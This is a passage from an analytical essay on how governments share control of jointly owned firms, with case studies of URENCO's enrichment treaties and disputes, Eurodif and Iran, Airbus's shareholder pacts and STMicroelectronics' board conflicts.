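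Under the Cardiff treaty, owning shares in ETC also does not entitle a shareholder to see classified information. Hibbs and Rengifo, in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013), describe the plants as "black boxes" because the firms that operate them do not, in principle, have access to the technology inside. Neither URENCO nor a government that seized one of its plants would therefore automatically know how to build more.

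Hibbs and Rengifo report that the Dutch parliament spent two years discussing the arrangements for adding a fourth government, while Germany and Britain ratified quickly. Some of that discussion must have taken place before the treaty was signed, because it took effect less than a year later.

### The dispute over Brazil

The Dutch first seriously tested the veto in the late 1970s. In 1975 West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. URENCO was to enrich uranium for the first of these reactors. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many Dutch members of parliament feared that Brazil would use the plutonium to make a bomb.

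Britain and West Germany wanted to deliver the uranium but needed Dutch consent, because Article II covers every export outside the three countries. The order was also a reason to enlarge the Almelo plant, and in March 1978 tens of thousands of people demonstrated there against the expansion.

The Dutch government could legally have blocked the export by refusing its consent, and the other two governments could not even give notice of leaving the treaty until 1981. Yet it gave way later in 1978, in return for stricter conditions on how Brazil would store any plutonium separated from the fuel. It had good reasons to avoid a complete break. West Germany was planning its own plant at Gronau, just across the border, and could have pressed for future expansion to take place there instead. The Netherlands also had far more at stake in its relations with Bonn than one fuel contract.

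The veto therefore led to a delay and better terms, although the treaty would have allowed the Dutch to stop the sale altogether. The delay probably did little harm in this case, because Brazil's programme fell so far behind that the first of the German reactors did not start until 2000. Much of the resistance came from the Dutch parliament. A cabinet negotiating in private might have accepted the German terms sooner, so how well a partner's veto works may depend on whether its legislature is following the negotiations.

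### The sale planned in 2013

In 2013 all of URENCO's owners were willing to sell, but they failed to. The British government wanted money to reduce the national debt. RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power made them more determined. The Dutch government had said in 2012 that it preferred to keep its share, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell too. Dutch officials thought the shares would fetch more if one buyer could control the company. Hibbs and Rengifo mention estimates that the whole firm might be worth about $15 billion.

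The Dutch attached conditions that amounted to a plan for public control without government ownership. The three governments would have had to approve each new shareholder and the size of its holding, and could have vetoed later sales and changes to the company's structure. They could also have taken away a shareholder's voting rights and dismissed directors who put security, safety or supply at risk. The other owners and possible buyers told the Dutch that investors would find these terms unpalatable. Hibbs and Rengifo wrote in October that the governments might reach agreement in November.

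The sale did not go through, and ownership remained in the same three blocks. Two obstacles seem to explain most of this. First, the governments could not easily satisfy both the Dutch and the buyers, and any one government could block a deal because the Joint Committee had to agree to it. Second, the business was becoming less attractive. Japan had shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the price of enrichment fell steeply over the following years. A buyer might have accepted the Dutch conditions at a low enough price, but the British government had promised not to sell without good value for taxpayers.

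In the Netherlands, the attempted sale left doubts about whether the state should have been willing to sell at all. In Tweede Kamer (2020), members of parliament asked the government what new public safeguards had appeared between 2009 and 2013 to justify deciding that it need not keep the shares permanently.

Much of the burden of deadlock fell on the German utilities, which had to keep an investment that no longer fitted their business and that they had wanted to sell since about the turn of the century. The same rule kept the shares away from outsiders whom one of the governments distrusted. The owners of an ordinary private company could have sold it without asking three governments, but the buyer might then have been open to pressure from another government.

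### The theft of centrifuge designs

URENCO's voting rules did not prevent Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from stealing its technology. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for an engineering firm that did research for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. A colleague reported suspicions about him, and in 1975 the Dutch authorities had him moved to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan at the end of that year with designs and the names of suppliers, and later led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, secret programmes in Libya and Iran also used the technology.

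Sharing probably made Khan's theft worse, but it was not the only cause. Pakistan's first centrifuge followed a Dutch design, which Khan could have seen even if the Netherlands had worked alone. Its second, better model followed a German design. The documents for that machine were in a Dutch building because the partners had pooled their research, and they needed translating, which gave Khan access to them. The basic failure was poor security at a Dutch subcontractor, which can also happen in a purely national project.

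A second leak came from Germany in the late 1980s, when German specialists who had worked for one of the centrifuge contractors sold designs to Iraq. As in the earlier invented example, where taking any one of three sites was enough, a thief needed only one weak point among the three countries.

Each partner also depended on the others' police. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Britain and West Germany had lost secrets too, but could do little about how the Dutch handled the case.

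The Treaty of Cardiff reduces the number of people who can see the designs, but it leaves prosecuting leaks entirely to the state where they happen. The other governments may only submit information and hear about the outcome.

### The British request of 2026

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had formally asked it to help rebuild a nuclear fuel cycle "for reactor fuel for defence purposes". The fuel is for submarines. *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that the company later confirmed the request concerned its Capenhurst site. Although this is a lawful request from an elected government and not a seizure, it tests how much control Britain's partners really have, because Britain wants to use a jointly owned technology for a national purpose they did not choose.

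The fullest account of the background is *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of nuclear experts. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since relied on the United States under a 1958 defence agreement. But the United States ended all production of highly enriched uranium in 1992 and now has no plant that can make it. With future American supplies in doubt, Britain announced in November 2024 that it would explore rebuilding its own production.

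umweltFAIRaendern's *Militärische Interessen* (2026), an article from a German anti-nuclear campaign site, links the request to uranium enriched to just under 20%. That figure fits a separate civilian project better. The UK government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* describes a grant of £196 million to URENCO, awarded in May 2024, for a plant to make more highly enriched fuel for advanced power reactors.

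Britain could try to use URENCO's existing plant to enrich uranium for its submarines. Article VI would allow this, since it bans weapons-grade uranium only when it is for bombs. The plant is under safeguards, but Britain could lawfully withdraw material from them for military use. The panel nevertheless doubts that the other owners would let a company founded for civilian purposes run a military operation. It expects Britain to build a separate plant with centrifuges from ETC.

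The Joint Committee has no clear power to stop that plant. Its veto over technology and materials covers transfers outside the three countries, and the plant would be inside one of them. Its veto over sites covers only URENCO's own installations. Article III forbids a partner to use centrifuges commercially outside the company, but making fuel for a navy is not a commercial activity. The Cardiff committee has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to one of its four members either. The treaties do not require Britain to put this decision to a vote, so the other governments cannot rely on a veto to stop it.

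The partners have one legal argument that the panel's analysis leaves out. Under Article IV, Britain may use information transferred to it under the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration, which Article I describes as commercial. Article IX of the Cardiff treaty contains a similar rule. The Netherlands or Germany could therefore claim that Britain needs their agreement before it uses shared knowledge in a military plant. Britain could answer that it would be buying finished machines from ETC and would not need the information inside them. That argument would be harder to make if British engineers had to adapt the machines to produce weapons-grade uranium.

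Other clauses support Britain. Article III obliges URENCO to use its best endeavours to fill orders from customers in any partner state, even if it has to build new capacity. If that state covers the shortfall in financing, URENCO must fill the order. The clause was presumably meant for power stations, but it does not exclude a navy. Article II of the Cardiff treaty also requires the four governments to ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in their territories.

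A tribunal may never rule on any of this, even if the partners have a sound legal case. Under both treaties, a dispute goes first to the relevant committee and then to direct negotiations. A government can then ask for arbitration, but any other government can block it by objecting on security grounds. Britain is unlikely to have a better reason to object than fuel for nuclear submarines.

### Votes in the centrifuge maker

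The partners have a better chance of stopping the plant through ETC, which Britain needs as a supplier. According to the panel, France, Germany or the Netherlands could instruct its representatives to vote against supplying the centrifuges. The treaties guarantee that URENCO and its French competitor can buy machines for their own enrichment plants, but this would not cover a separate British military plant.

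France is in the strongest position to refuse, because the French state controls Orano, which owns half of ETC. The Dutch and German positions are less certain because their stakes are in URENCO, which owns the other half, and the effect of their opposition would depend on how URENCO's owners decide to cast its vote. Germany would also have to persuade RWE and E.ON, which own the German stake, before it could oppose the plant as an owner.

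None of the three seems likely to try. France already fuels naval reactors with uranium from its own ETC-equipped plant, although that uranium is low-enriched, so it could hardly object to the principle. On the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament in a letter that URENCO was "obliged to cooperate" (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). According to the letter, Britain had reserved the right to use URENCO's technology for national defence when the company was founded. The cabinet also thought the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

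The letter does not cite an article for the obligation, and the panel could not establish whether anyone wrote down the British reservation in 1970. Article III's rule on filling orders might be part of the basis, but this is a guess. The vagueness is a weakness of the arrangement. If a partner's reserved rights are not in the published text, the other states' parliaments cannot know what they have agreed to, and a later incumbent could claim that the rights go further than the founders intended.

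Germany had made no public statement on the request by the time the panel's analysis appeared, perhaps because the government does not own the German shares and so faced less pressure to comment. It may also have preferred to avoid a public debate.

### Germany's plan to buy the utilities' shares

In November 2026 reports emerged that the German government intended to buy the third of URENCO held by RWE and E.ON. It was prepared to pay €4 billion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026), a price that would value the whole company at about €12 billion. The plan came to light when a new €4 billion item appeared in negotiations over the 2027 federal budget. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported that the government and the two companies declined to comment.

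According to *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026), government sources told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Britain had asked Berlin to help keep URENCO in European hands. The sources said there had also been American interest in buying shares, and that the German government had quickly agreed to step in to prevent such a purchase. The two utilities reportedly wanted to sell partly because URENCO was doing more military work at Britain's request.

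Germany could have kept an American buyer out without buying the shares itself, because a change of ownership needs unanimous approval in the Joint Committee and any of the three governments could have refused. But a refusal would have left the utilities with shares they did not want, as in 2013, and one of the allies would have had to oppose the United States openly. That would have been awkward for Britain while it still depended on American uranium for its submarines. Buying the shares solves both problems, though Germany has to pay for them. Article I also lets each government hold its third directly or nominate a company to hold it, so the partners would have little reason to object.

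The purchase would give Berlin a shareholder's vote in addition to its veto in the Committee, and a more direct say in how URENCO votes at ETC. A government that bought the shares partly to please Britain is unlikely to use that vote against the submarine plan, but a later one might, particularly since the plan is controversial in Germany. Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reports had stunned her, and objected to the firm's turn towards military uses. Her ministry supervises nuclear safety in the state, including at the Gronau plant. Roderich Kiesewetter, a foreign and defence policy specialist in the governing Christian Democrats, welcomed the purchase in *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026).

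Direct ownership also has a disadvantage. Until now, a German chancellor who wanted to replace URENCO's directors for political reasons would have had to work through two listed companies that had their own shareholders and little interest in military or diplomatic uses of uranium. After the purchase, governments would own all three blocks of shares, and each could more easily give orders to the people voting its third.

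Britain could also leave the Treaty of Almelo on a year's notice if its partners resisted. Its duties on secrecy, safeguards and the spread of weapons would continue, but the treaty does not extend the bans on commercial competition and on using shared information beyond its departure. The Cardiff treaty, however, runs for thirty years from July 2006, and no government can withdraw alone during that time. Until 2036, Britain therefore has to deal with its partners in ETC or develop a centrifuge without them.

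### Eurodif and Iran

Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, an older process than URENCO's. It pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more often. The process requires huge amounts of electricity and is economical only on a very large scale, so the partners built a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France, with nuclear reactors next to it to supply the power. France kept the barrier technology secret from the other partners, who paid for a share of the output.

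France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran, then under the Shah, took over its 10% stake. Iran held this stake through Sofidif, a French company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, and the French state owned the other 60%. Iran therefore had a tenth of the investment in Eurodif (40% of 25%), but France controlled all of Sofidif's votes. By adding these to the votes from its direct stake of about 28%, France could cast roughly 53% of the votes in Eurodif while owning about 43% of it.

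Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant and added $180 million in 1977. In return, Iran had the right to buy 10% of the plant's enriched uranium for the reactors the Shah planned to build.

The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government in Tehran cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. Eurodif claimed damages, and a French court froze the money France owed Iran. When Iran's leaders later wanted both the uranium and the repayment of the loan, France refused to deliver any uranium. Iran still owned its shares, but could not use them to force the plant to deliver.

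The dispute lasted more than a decade. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and a similar sum a year later, while groups linked to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. The two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991. France paid back about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding but gave up its claim to the uranium. American consumer prices had more than doubled since the loan, so the repayment was worth considerably less than what Iran had lent.

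France had some justification for its refusal, since Iran broke its contracts first and many governments would have hesitated to send enriched uranium to a revolutionary state at war with Iraq. Italy, Belgium and Spain kept receiving theirs. The French refusal therefore does not show that host governments generally cheat their partners, but it does show that a minority shareholding is worth little once the host decides to withhold the product, whether for good reasons or bad. Iran got most of its leverage from the hostages and legal claims, and hardly any from its shareholding.

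The episode damaged trust in shared enrichment for a long time. When European governments and others suggested that Iran rely on foreign or multinational plants instead of enriching uranium itself, Iranian officials cited Eurodif as proof that a foreign host could cut off their supply.

### One plant or several

The partners in URENCO are much less exposed to this danger. If Britain refused to ship uranium from Capenhurst, the Dutch and Germans could still use Almelo and Gronau. They could also retaliate, for example by blocking URENCO's exports in the Joint Committee. Iran had no plant of its own, no access to the technology and no veto over what France sold to others. Buying a few more shares would not have given it these protections.

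Technology had a lot to do with the difference. A centrifuge plant consists of many small machines, so the owners can split production among several countries without losing much efficiency. With diffusion, three smaller plants would have cost far more than one large one, and the partners would have paid for their security in every kilogram of fuel. (France itself later replaced the diffusion plant with one that uses ETC's centrifuges.)

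But having several plants also gives each host government more to seize. A government that seized Capenhurst would have a working enrichment plant and the staff who run it, even if it lost access to the other sites. If the Dutch had instead taken an equal share in a single plant abroad, Khan might have had no secret documents to translate in Almelo. A more important protection against seizure is that no URENCO partner can easily keep its plant supplied with new centrifuges alone. The partners share the supply of centrifuges through ETC, and new centrifuges are the one thing Britain still has to ask the others for.

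## Airbus: from government vetoes to capped state shareholdings

Airbus competes with Boeing for airline orders, so a deadlock among its owners can delay decisions and lose it sales. For thirteen years France, Germany and Spain controlled its parent company through a shareholder pact that gave Paris and Berlin vetoes over management. In 2013 they gave up these vetoes and accepted smaller stakes.

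### From consortium to shareholder pact

A French and a German company founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 to build a European airliner, and each held half. The Spanish company CASA joined the next year, and British Aerospace took 20% in 1979. The partners built sections of the aircraft in their own factories and charged the consortium, which sold the finished aircraft. Each partner kept its own accounts, and nobody at the consortium's centre knew the full cost of an aircraft. The partners' governments lent money for new models and expected factory work at home in return.

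In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one company, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), with its legal seat in the Netherlands. EADS owned 80% of Airbus, and in 2006 it bought the rest from BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor.

The French and German blocks each began with about 30% of EADS. By 2012, share sales had reduced them to 22.35% each, and Spain held 5.45%, according to FlightGlobal. Together the three blocks still held just over half the shares, according to *New Reduced <30% EADS Shareholder Consortium In Effect* (2013) by De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, the German state's lawyers. They could win any ordinary vote if they agreed. If France and Germany disagreed, neither could win without the support of many outside shareholders, and either could veto important management decisions.

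Private companies held many of these shares on the states' behalf. In France, the state's holding company Sogepa shared the block with Lagardère, a media group. In Germany, the carmaker Daimler cast all the block's votes, including those of Dedalus, an investor group that owned some of the shares. The figures in Airbus Group's *Registration Document 2013* (2014) imply that Daimler had 22.3% of the votes until December 2012 but owned only 14.9% of the company.

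Parity also applied to management. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair, and head offices in both Paris and Munich. This made it hard for either government to put its own candidate in sole charge, but the company had to pay for many functions twice.

The arrangement also gave governments little incentive to control costs. A state with 15% of the shares, roughly what France owned in 2012, bears only 15% of the cost of keeping an unneeded factory open at home, while the wages, tax revenue and political support all stay in that country. Giving a second government a veto does not necessarily prevent this waste, because that government may demand a factory in its own country instead of objecting.

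### A president's candidate

In 2004 France made the clearest attempt by one government to put its own candidate in charge of EADS. President Jacques Chirac backed Noël Forgeard, the French head of Airbus, who had once advised him. Forgeard hoped to become the only chief executive, which would have ended parity between France and Germany in France's favour, but the German side refused.

The owners agreed in December 2004 that Forgeard would share the post with Tom Enders, a German. They then argued for months over who would run Airbus and how much control Forgeard would keep over it. The two men took office only in June 2005, and another German, Gustav Humbert, became head of Airbus.

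Parity therefore stopped a president's candidate from taking sole charge, though it did not keep him out of the leadership. Chirac's support for a qualified executive was far from a seizure of the company. But if a French president had wanted to misuse EADS, the German co-chief executive and the German veto would have been obstacles. Parity also led to half a year of argument among the company's leaders while it was building the largest airliner in the world.

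### The A380 delays

That airliner, the A380, had about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed much of it, for the front and rear sections of the fuselage, which Airbus then shipped to Toulouse for final assembly. They used an older version of the design software than their French colleagues, and the two versions did not exchange data properly. When workers tried to connect the sections, many cables were too short, and German electricians had to come to Toulouse to rework the wiring by hand.

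On 13 June 2006 EADS announced a delay of six to seven months to A380 deliveries, and its shares fell by 26% the next day. In October it announced a further delay of about a year and said the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, well over a year late.

National rivalry was only part of the cause of the A380's delays. The aircraft was unusually complex, and each airline wanted a different cabin, which required different wiring. Building an aircraft in several countries is also difficult whoever owns the manufacturer. Boeing had no government shareholders, yet it delivered its 787 more than three years late after spreading the work among many suppliers.

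However, the political bargain made these problems harder to solve. France and Germany both wanted a major share of the A380 work, so they split it between Toulouse and Hamburg. The old national companies had kept many of their own methods after the merger, and a manager who tried to impose one country's software on the other risked a dispute between the owners. Parity helped to keep the incompatible software in use and made it harder for anyone to take charge, though it probably did not cause the wiring problem by itself.

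Forgeard and Humbert both resigned in July 2006, so each country lost one senior manager. Christian Streiff, a Frenchman from outside the company, took over Airbus but left after about three months because he thought he lacked the powers to carry out his recovery plan. The plan that followed in February 2007 cut 10,000 jobs, including 4,300 in France and 3,700 in Germany. The company had postponed the announcement while the two countries argued over who would build parts of its next airliner, the A350.

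In July 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed that EADS would have one chairman and one chief executive. The chairman was German, and the Frenchman Louis Gallois became sole chief executive. Tom Enders, who had shared that post with Gallois, left it to lead Airbus, FlightGlobal later reported. The reform gave managers a clearer chain of command, but the two politicians had decided it themselves, and both governments kept their vetoes.

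### The merger with BAE Systems

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems said they were discussing a merger. EADS shareholders would have owned 60% of the new company and BAE shareholders 40%. Enders had become chief executive of EADS that summer and wanted to strengthen its weak defence business. BAE also had the close ties to the American defence department that EADS lacked.

Britain wanted strict limits on French and German state influence, partly to protect BAE's American contracts. France did not want to rule out buying more shares, and Germany insisted on parity with France. The companies ended the talks on 10 October.

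FlightGlobal attributes the failure to Merkel, who thought the merger would cost German jobs and create a British-French axis inside the company. DW's *New era begins at EADS* (2013) also blames the German government. The merger might have failed anyway, because many investors in both companies thought it was poor value.

The German veto was arguably a form of protection. The merger would have diluted the German block from 22.35% to about 13.4%, in a company with far more British staff and assets. If Merkel was right about a British-French axis, the veto kept the British and French governments from gaining too much power over the German government.

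But Merkel was mainly protecting Germany's influence, and neither government had threatened to seize anything. Germany also bore little of the commercial risk, because its public bodies owned only about 2.6% of EADS at the time, through Dedalus. She used her power over the firm to overrule its managers for the sake of German jobs, which is political control even if the merger was a bad idea. It falls short of capture, because she could block the merger but could not run EADS or make it do a different deal.

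### Why the governments gave up their vetoes

Less than two months later, on 5 December 2012, the governments agreed to abandon the pact. Governments caught in Scharpf's joint-decision trap rarely abandon such arrangements, but the private companies in this pact could leave by selling their shares, and Daimler and Lagardère wanted to. If Daimler left, Germany would lose the company that voted on its behalf, while France would still own about 15% directly. Germany had to buy shares or accept a smaller role.

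The German government decided to buy shares. Purchases by KfW, a German state bank, and a company it controlled raised the state's stake by 7.39 percentage points to 10.15%, according to De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek. France and Spain sold some of their shares. The reform was a retreat from control by all three states, but Germany owned more of the company than before.

EADS also helped to pay for the change by buying €500 million of its own shares from Lagardère, as part of a programme to buy back up to 15% of its stock for at most €3.75 billion. It could afford this because it had more than €12 billion in cash. A poorer company might have had to wait for outside investors to replace the owners who wanted to leave.

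### The rules of 2013

Shareholders approved the new rules on 27 March 2013. They set limits on the states as well as on outside buyers:

- France and Germany would each hold about 12% of the votes and Spain about 4%. Their total had to stay below 30%, the level at which Dutch law would oblige them to offer to buy the whole company.
- If one state wanted to sell, the others had the right to buy the shares first.
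- No other shareholder could hold more than 15%, alone or with allies. Any excess would go to a foundation that had to copy the way other shareholders voted. A buyer could escape the limit by making a public offer that won at least 80% of the shares.
- No shareholder or group of directors had a veto over management. At least eight of the twelve directors had to be independent.

Enders said in a statement released by Airbus that the company would now operate without "outside interference", and he told shareholders that EADS would become a normal company. The board could decide on mergers and alliances without first asking the three governments. Enders soon used this freedom to create a single operational headquarters in Toulouse, and the company moved 116 jobs there from Paris and 75 from Munich. FlightGlobal reports that the choice of Toulouse was also seen as a way to reassure Paris, because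 the chief executive and chief finance officer were now both German. Managers still had to consider national balance, but they could decide for themselves how to handle it.

The states kept more power than Enders suggested. France and Germany each have a separate security agreement, under which a subsidiary holds sensitive military assets. Each government can approve or reject three outside directors of its subsidiary but cannot choose them. Two of these three must also sit on the company's main board, so France and Germany can each reject candidates for two of its twelve seats. They also promised to support one independent Spanish candidate put forward by Spain.

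France can also veto certain changes to the company's nuclear missile business, and can buy that business if, for example, an outsider acquires more than 15% of the company. These rights are much narrower than the old vetoes because they protect France's nuclear weapons without giving it a say over which airliner to build.

### What happens when France and Germany disagree

Under the new pact, France and Germany consult each other when a merger or another major decision needs a shareholder vote. If they cannot agree, each votes as it likes, so a lone objector has only its own stake of about 12%. A disagreement between them therefore no longer blocks a business decision. The pact still protects the rules that limit each government, which are in the articles of association (the company's basic rules). All three states must vote against any change to the articles unless both France and Germany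 support it.

Their combined vote is large enough to matter. In 2026 France and Germany each owned 10.8% and Spain 4.1%, according to AFM.aero's *Airbus Appoints Amparo Moraleda as Board Chair in 2026* (2026). If the thresholds of 2013 still apply, these stakes have the following effect:

| Decision | Support needed | Who could block it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid that escapes the 15% limit | 80% of shares | France and Germany together |
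| Certain changes to the articles | 75% of votes cast | All three states together |
| New shares worth over €500 million, without first refusal for existing owners | 75% of votes cast | All three states together |
| Ordinary resolution | Over half of votes cast | The states only if about half the shares or fewer vote |

Under the arrangement in the second row, France and Germany can each veto certain changes to the articles, because either can make all three states vote no. Together the three states hold 25.7%, just above the quarter they need to block a change if every shareholder votes. If their stakes shrink much further, they will be able to block a change only when some other shareholders don't vote.

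The third row qualifies FlightGlobal's view that the new rules would have made Merkel's veto of the BAE merger impossible. EADS would have had to issue far more than €500 million in new shares to pay BAE's owners, so under the new rules the merger would probably have needed 75% of the votes cast. Germany's 12% could have blocked it alone only if fewer than half the shares had voted, but France and Germany together could have blocked it at almost any likely turnout.

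The articles exempt France's holding company from the 15% limit, even outside the pact, because it already owned more than 15% when the limit took effect. This could have given France an advantage, but a side agreement removes the exemption if France ends or leaves the pact without good cause. A French government that broke with Germany to buy control would then face the limit. France regains the exemption if Germany's share of the votes stays below 3% for three months. Germany's stake therefore helps keep France below the limit, as well as giving Berlin a vote. If a future German government sold its shares to raise money, it would weaken that restraint.

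These protections are contracts under Dutch law. Arbitrators in The Hague settle disputes over the pact, so neither France nor Germany can take one to its own courts. Contracts alone would not stop a host government that used its police or changed the law.

### Airbus in 2026

The company took the name Airbus after the reform. According to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026), France and Germany each held 11% of the company at the end of 2025, Spain held 4% and other investors held 74%. All twelve directors except the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, counted as independent. Some independent directors may also need government approval under the security agreements, so their independence does not mean that a state had no say.

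The old balance between French and German leaders survived the end of the pact, at least for a while. Under Enders, a German, the chairman was French. Faury, who is French, succeeded Enders in 2019, and the German René Obermann became chairman the following year. No rule required this, but the board may have wanted to avoid trouble with the two governments, or it may have chosen the best candidates from two countries with large aircraft industries.

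In April 2026 Airbus (2026) announced that Amparo Moraleda, who is Spanish, would replace Obermann as chair on 1 October. AFM.aero describes her as the first Airbus chair who is neither French nor German. *Airbus stellt Verwaltungsrat personell neu auf* (2026) reports that Airbus also named to its board the heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML and the tyre maker Michelin, both of whom are French.

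French critics worry more about the executives. Airbus appointed Lars Wagner, the German head of the engine maker MTU, to run its commercial aircraft business from January 2026 (Airbus, 2025). That business brings in 70% of the group's revenue. Germans also run defence and space, finance and human resources, according to *Airbus* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in the Greek aviation press. Frenchmen still hold the top job and run the helicopter business.

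Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026) presents Wagner as the likely successor to Faury, whose future the board is due to decide in 2027. In it, the analyst Claire Martel argues that each appointment is legitimate on its own, but that together they upset a balance on which France and Germany built the company.

The process is very different from the one that produced Forgeard's appointment. Under Airbus' *Corporate Governance* (2026), the chief executive proposes the members of the executive committee and the board approves them. Neither government can fill half the posts by right. The choice of the next chief executive will be a better test than Wagner's appointment, especially since France will elect a president in the same year. A new president might press the board to keep a French chief executive. France could not impose one with its 11% stake,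 but the board might still listen to a government that buys Airbus' military equipment and hosts its largest factories.

In June 2026, at the opening of an assembly line in Toulouse, Faury publicly criticised French bureaucracy and the country's lack of competitiveness. Guillot (2026), in *Le premier gros coup de semonce du patron d'Airbus*, took this as a warning to politicians in office and to those preparing for the 2027 elections. A chief executive who owed his job to the French president would probably have been more careful. But business leaders often complain about taxes and paperwork, so the speech is weak evidence of how Airbus would respond to a serious threat.

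Defence contracts give governments more direct leverage than their shares do. France and Germany had planned to build a new fighter together under the FCAS programme, with Airbus as the main German contractor and Dassault Aviation as the French one, but the project collapsed in 2026. Obermann, still chairman at the time, defended the decision to stop it (*Airbus verteidigt Aus von Eurofighter-Nachfolger FCAS*, 2026), and two weeks later he called for an end to "industrial nationalism" in defence (*Airbus plädiert für Ende von Industrienationalismus*, 2026). The 2013 reform could not prevent such disputes because governments still decide which weapons to buy and where they want them built.

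### Did rivalry or withdrawal protect the firm?

France and Germany may have protected Airbus from each other. Germany's refusal to let Forgeard run EADS alone supports this interpretation, as does the fact that neither country took over the company during the pact's thirteen years. But nobody knows whether either would have tried without the other's veto.

The evidence on management better fits the other reading, that Airbus became freer only when the governments stepped back. Under the old pact, politicians influenced who ran the company and whether it could merge, and managers had to divide jobs and factories between countries. Two governments with vetoes were less dangerous than one government in sole control, but they still interfered often. After 2013 the board could make most of these decisions itself.

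It is harder to show that this made the company more successful. Revenue grew from €49.1 billion in 2011 to €73.4 billion in 2025, but inflation and the growth of air travel would account for much of that, and Boeing's problems helped too.

The two readings also overlap. Neither France nor Germany would have been likely to accept a limit on its own stake if the other had remained free to buy more. Each gave up power because the other did, and each keeps enough shares to stop the other from changing the terms. Their rivalry now helps to keep both governments out of Airbus's management, which it used to disrupt.

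Besides the shareholdings, the division of production among countries protects Airbus. The company builds wings in Wales, large parts of the fuselage in Hamburg and tail sections in Spain, so no host state could capture a working aircraft manufacturer by sending in its police. A French government that seized the Toulouse factories would have assembly lines but could not complete many aircraft without the other countries. Governments divided the work this way mainly to secure jobs, and the arrangement can be expensive, as it was for the A380.

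## STMicroelectronics: an Italian attempt to change the leadership of a Franco-Italian firm

France and Italy own equal shares of STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for cars, factories and phones. In 2025 the Italian government tried to replace the French chief executive, Jean-Marc Chéry, and to put a close aide of its economy minister on the board that supervises him. Both attempts failed, even though the French members of the board reportedly supported the aide. By the end of 2026 an Italian chaired the board and Chéry was still chief executive.

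### Equal halves of a minority stake

The French and Italian state chipmakers merged in 1987 to form the company, which has its legal seat in the Netherlands. According to STMicroelectronics' *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the American securities regulator, it had 12,645 employees in Italy and 12,509 in France at the end of 2025, out of about 49,000. The police in each country could therefore reach about a quarter of the staff.

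The two states hold their shares through a Dutch company, ST Holding. A 2024 filing on STMicroelectronics records that the holding's predecessor owned 90% of the chipmaker before its stock market listing in 1994 and less than half by 1999. ST Holding now has 27.5% of the shares, which gives it about 28% of the votes because the company's own shares do not vote. Half of ST Holding belongs to the Italian economy ministry and half to Bpifrance, a French state investment bank. Their shareholder pact contains four important rules:

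- ST Holding can use its votes only in a way that both states accept.
- Each state may propose the same number of members for the Supervisory Board, currently three out of nine, and ST Holding must vote for them.
- One state proposes the board's chair and the other its vice-chair, and they swap every three years.
- Neither state may buy shares in the chipmaker except through ST Holding.

The chipmaker's own rules add two more obstacles. Shareholders can appoint someone to the Supervisory Board, or to the Managing Board that runs the company, only if the Supervisory Board proposes that person. The Supervisory Board needs the agreement of three quarters of its members, or seven of nine, to make a decision, so any three members can block one. Each state's three nominees therefore have a veto if they vote together, as do the three members whom neither state proposes.

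Press reports call these last three the independent members, but that depends on the definition. In *Alerte n° 67 concernant ST Microelectronics N.V* (2026), the French asset managers' association AFG counted six of the nine members as free of conflicts of interest, so at least three of those six were state nominees.

### The refusal of Marcello Sala

The Italian side had recently supported Chéry. Before the 2024 annual meeting, the chairman, Nicolas Dufourcq, and the vice-chairman, Maurizio Tamagnini, jointly asked him to stay on, according to STMicroelectronics. Dufourcq heads Bpifrance, and Tamagnini held one of the Italian seats. Shareholders then reappointed Chéry for three years.

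By February 2025 the Italian government had changed its mind. Bloomberg's *Italy Seeks to Remove STMicro CEO Over Poor Performance* (2025) reported that it wanted to replace the chief executive, though Italian officials admitted they might be unable to. On 19 March, STMicroelectronics (2025) announced that Tamagnini had resigned from the board.

Italy wanted to give the empty seat to Marcello Sala, who ran the economy ministry's department for state-owned companies and was a close aide to the minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti. Sala did not plan to leave the ministry immediately, according to Reuters' *Italian top government official seen joining STMicroelectronics supervisory board* (2025). For another Italian seat, the government chose Simonetta Acri, a former executive at Italy's export credit agency.

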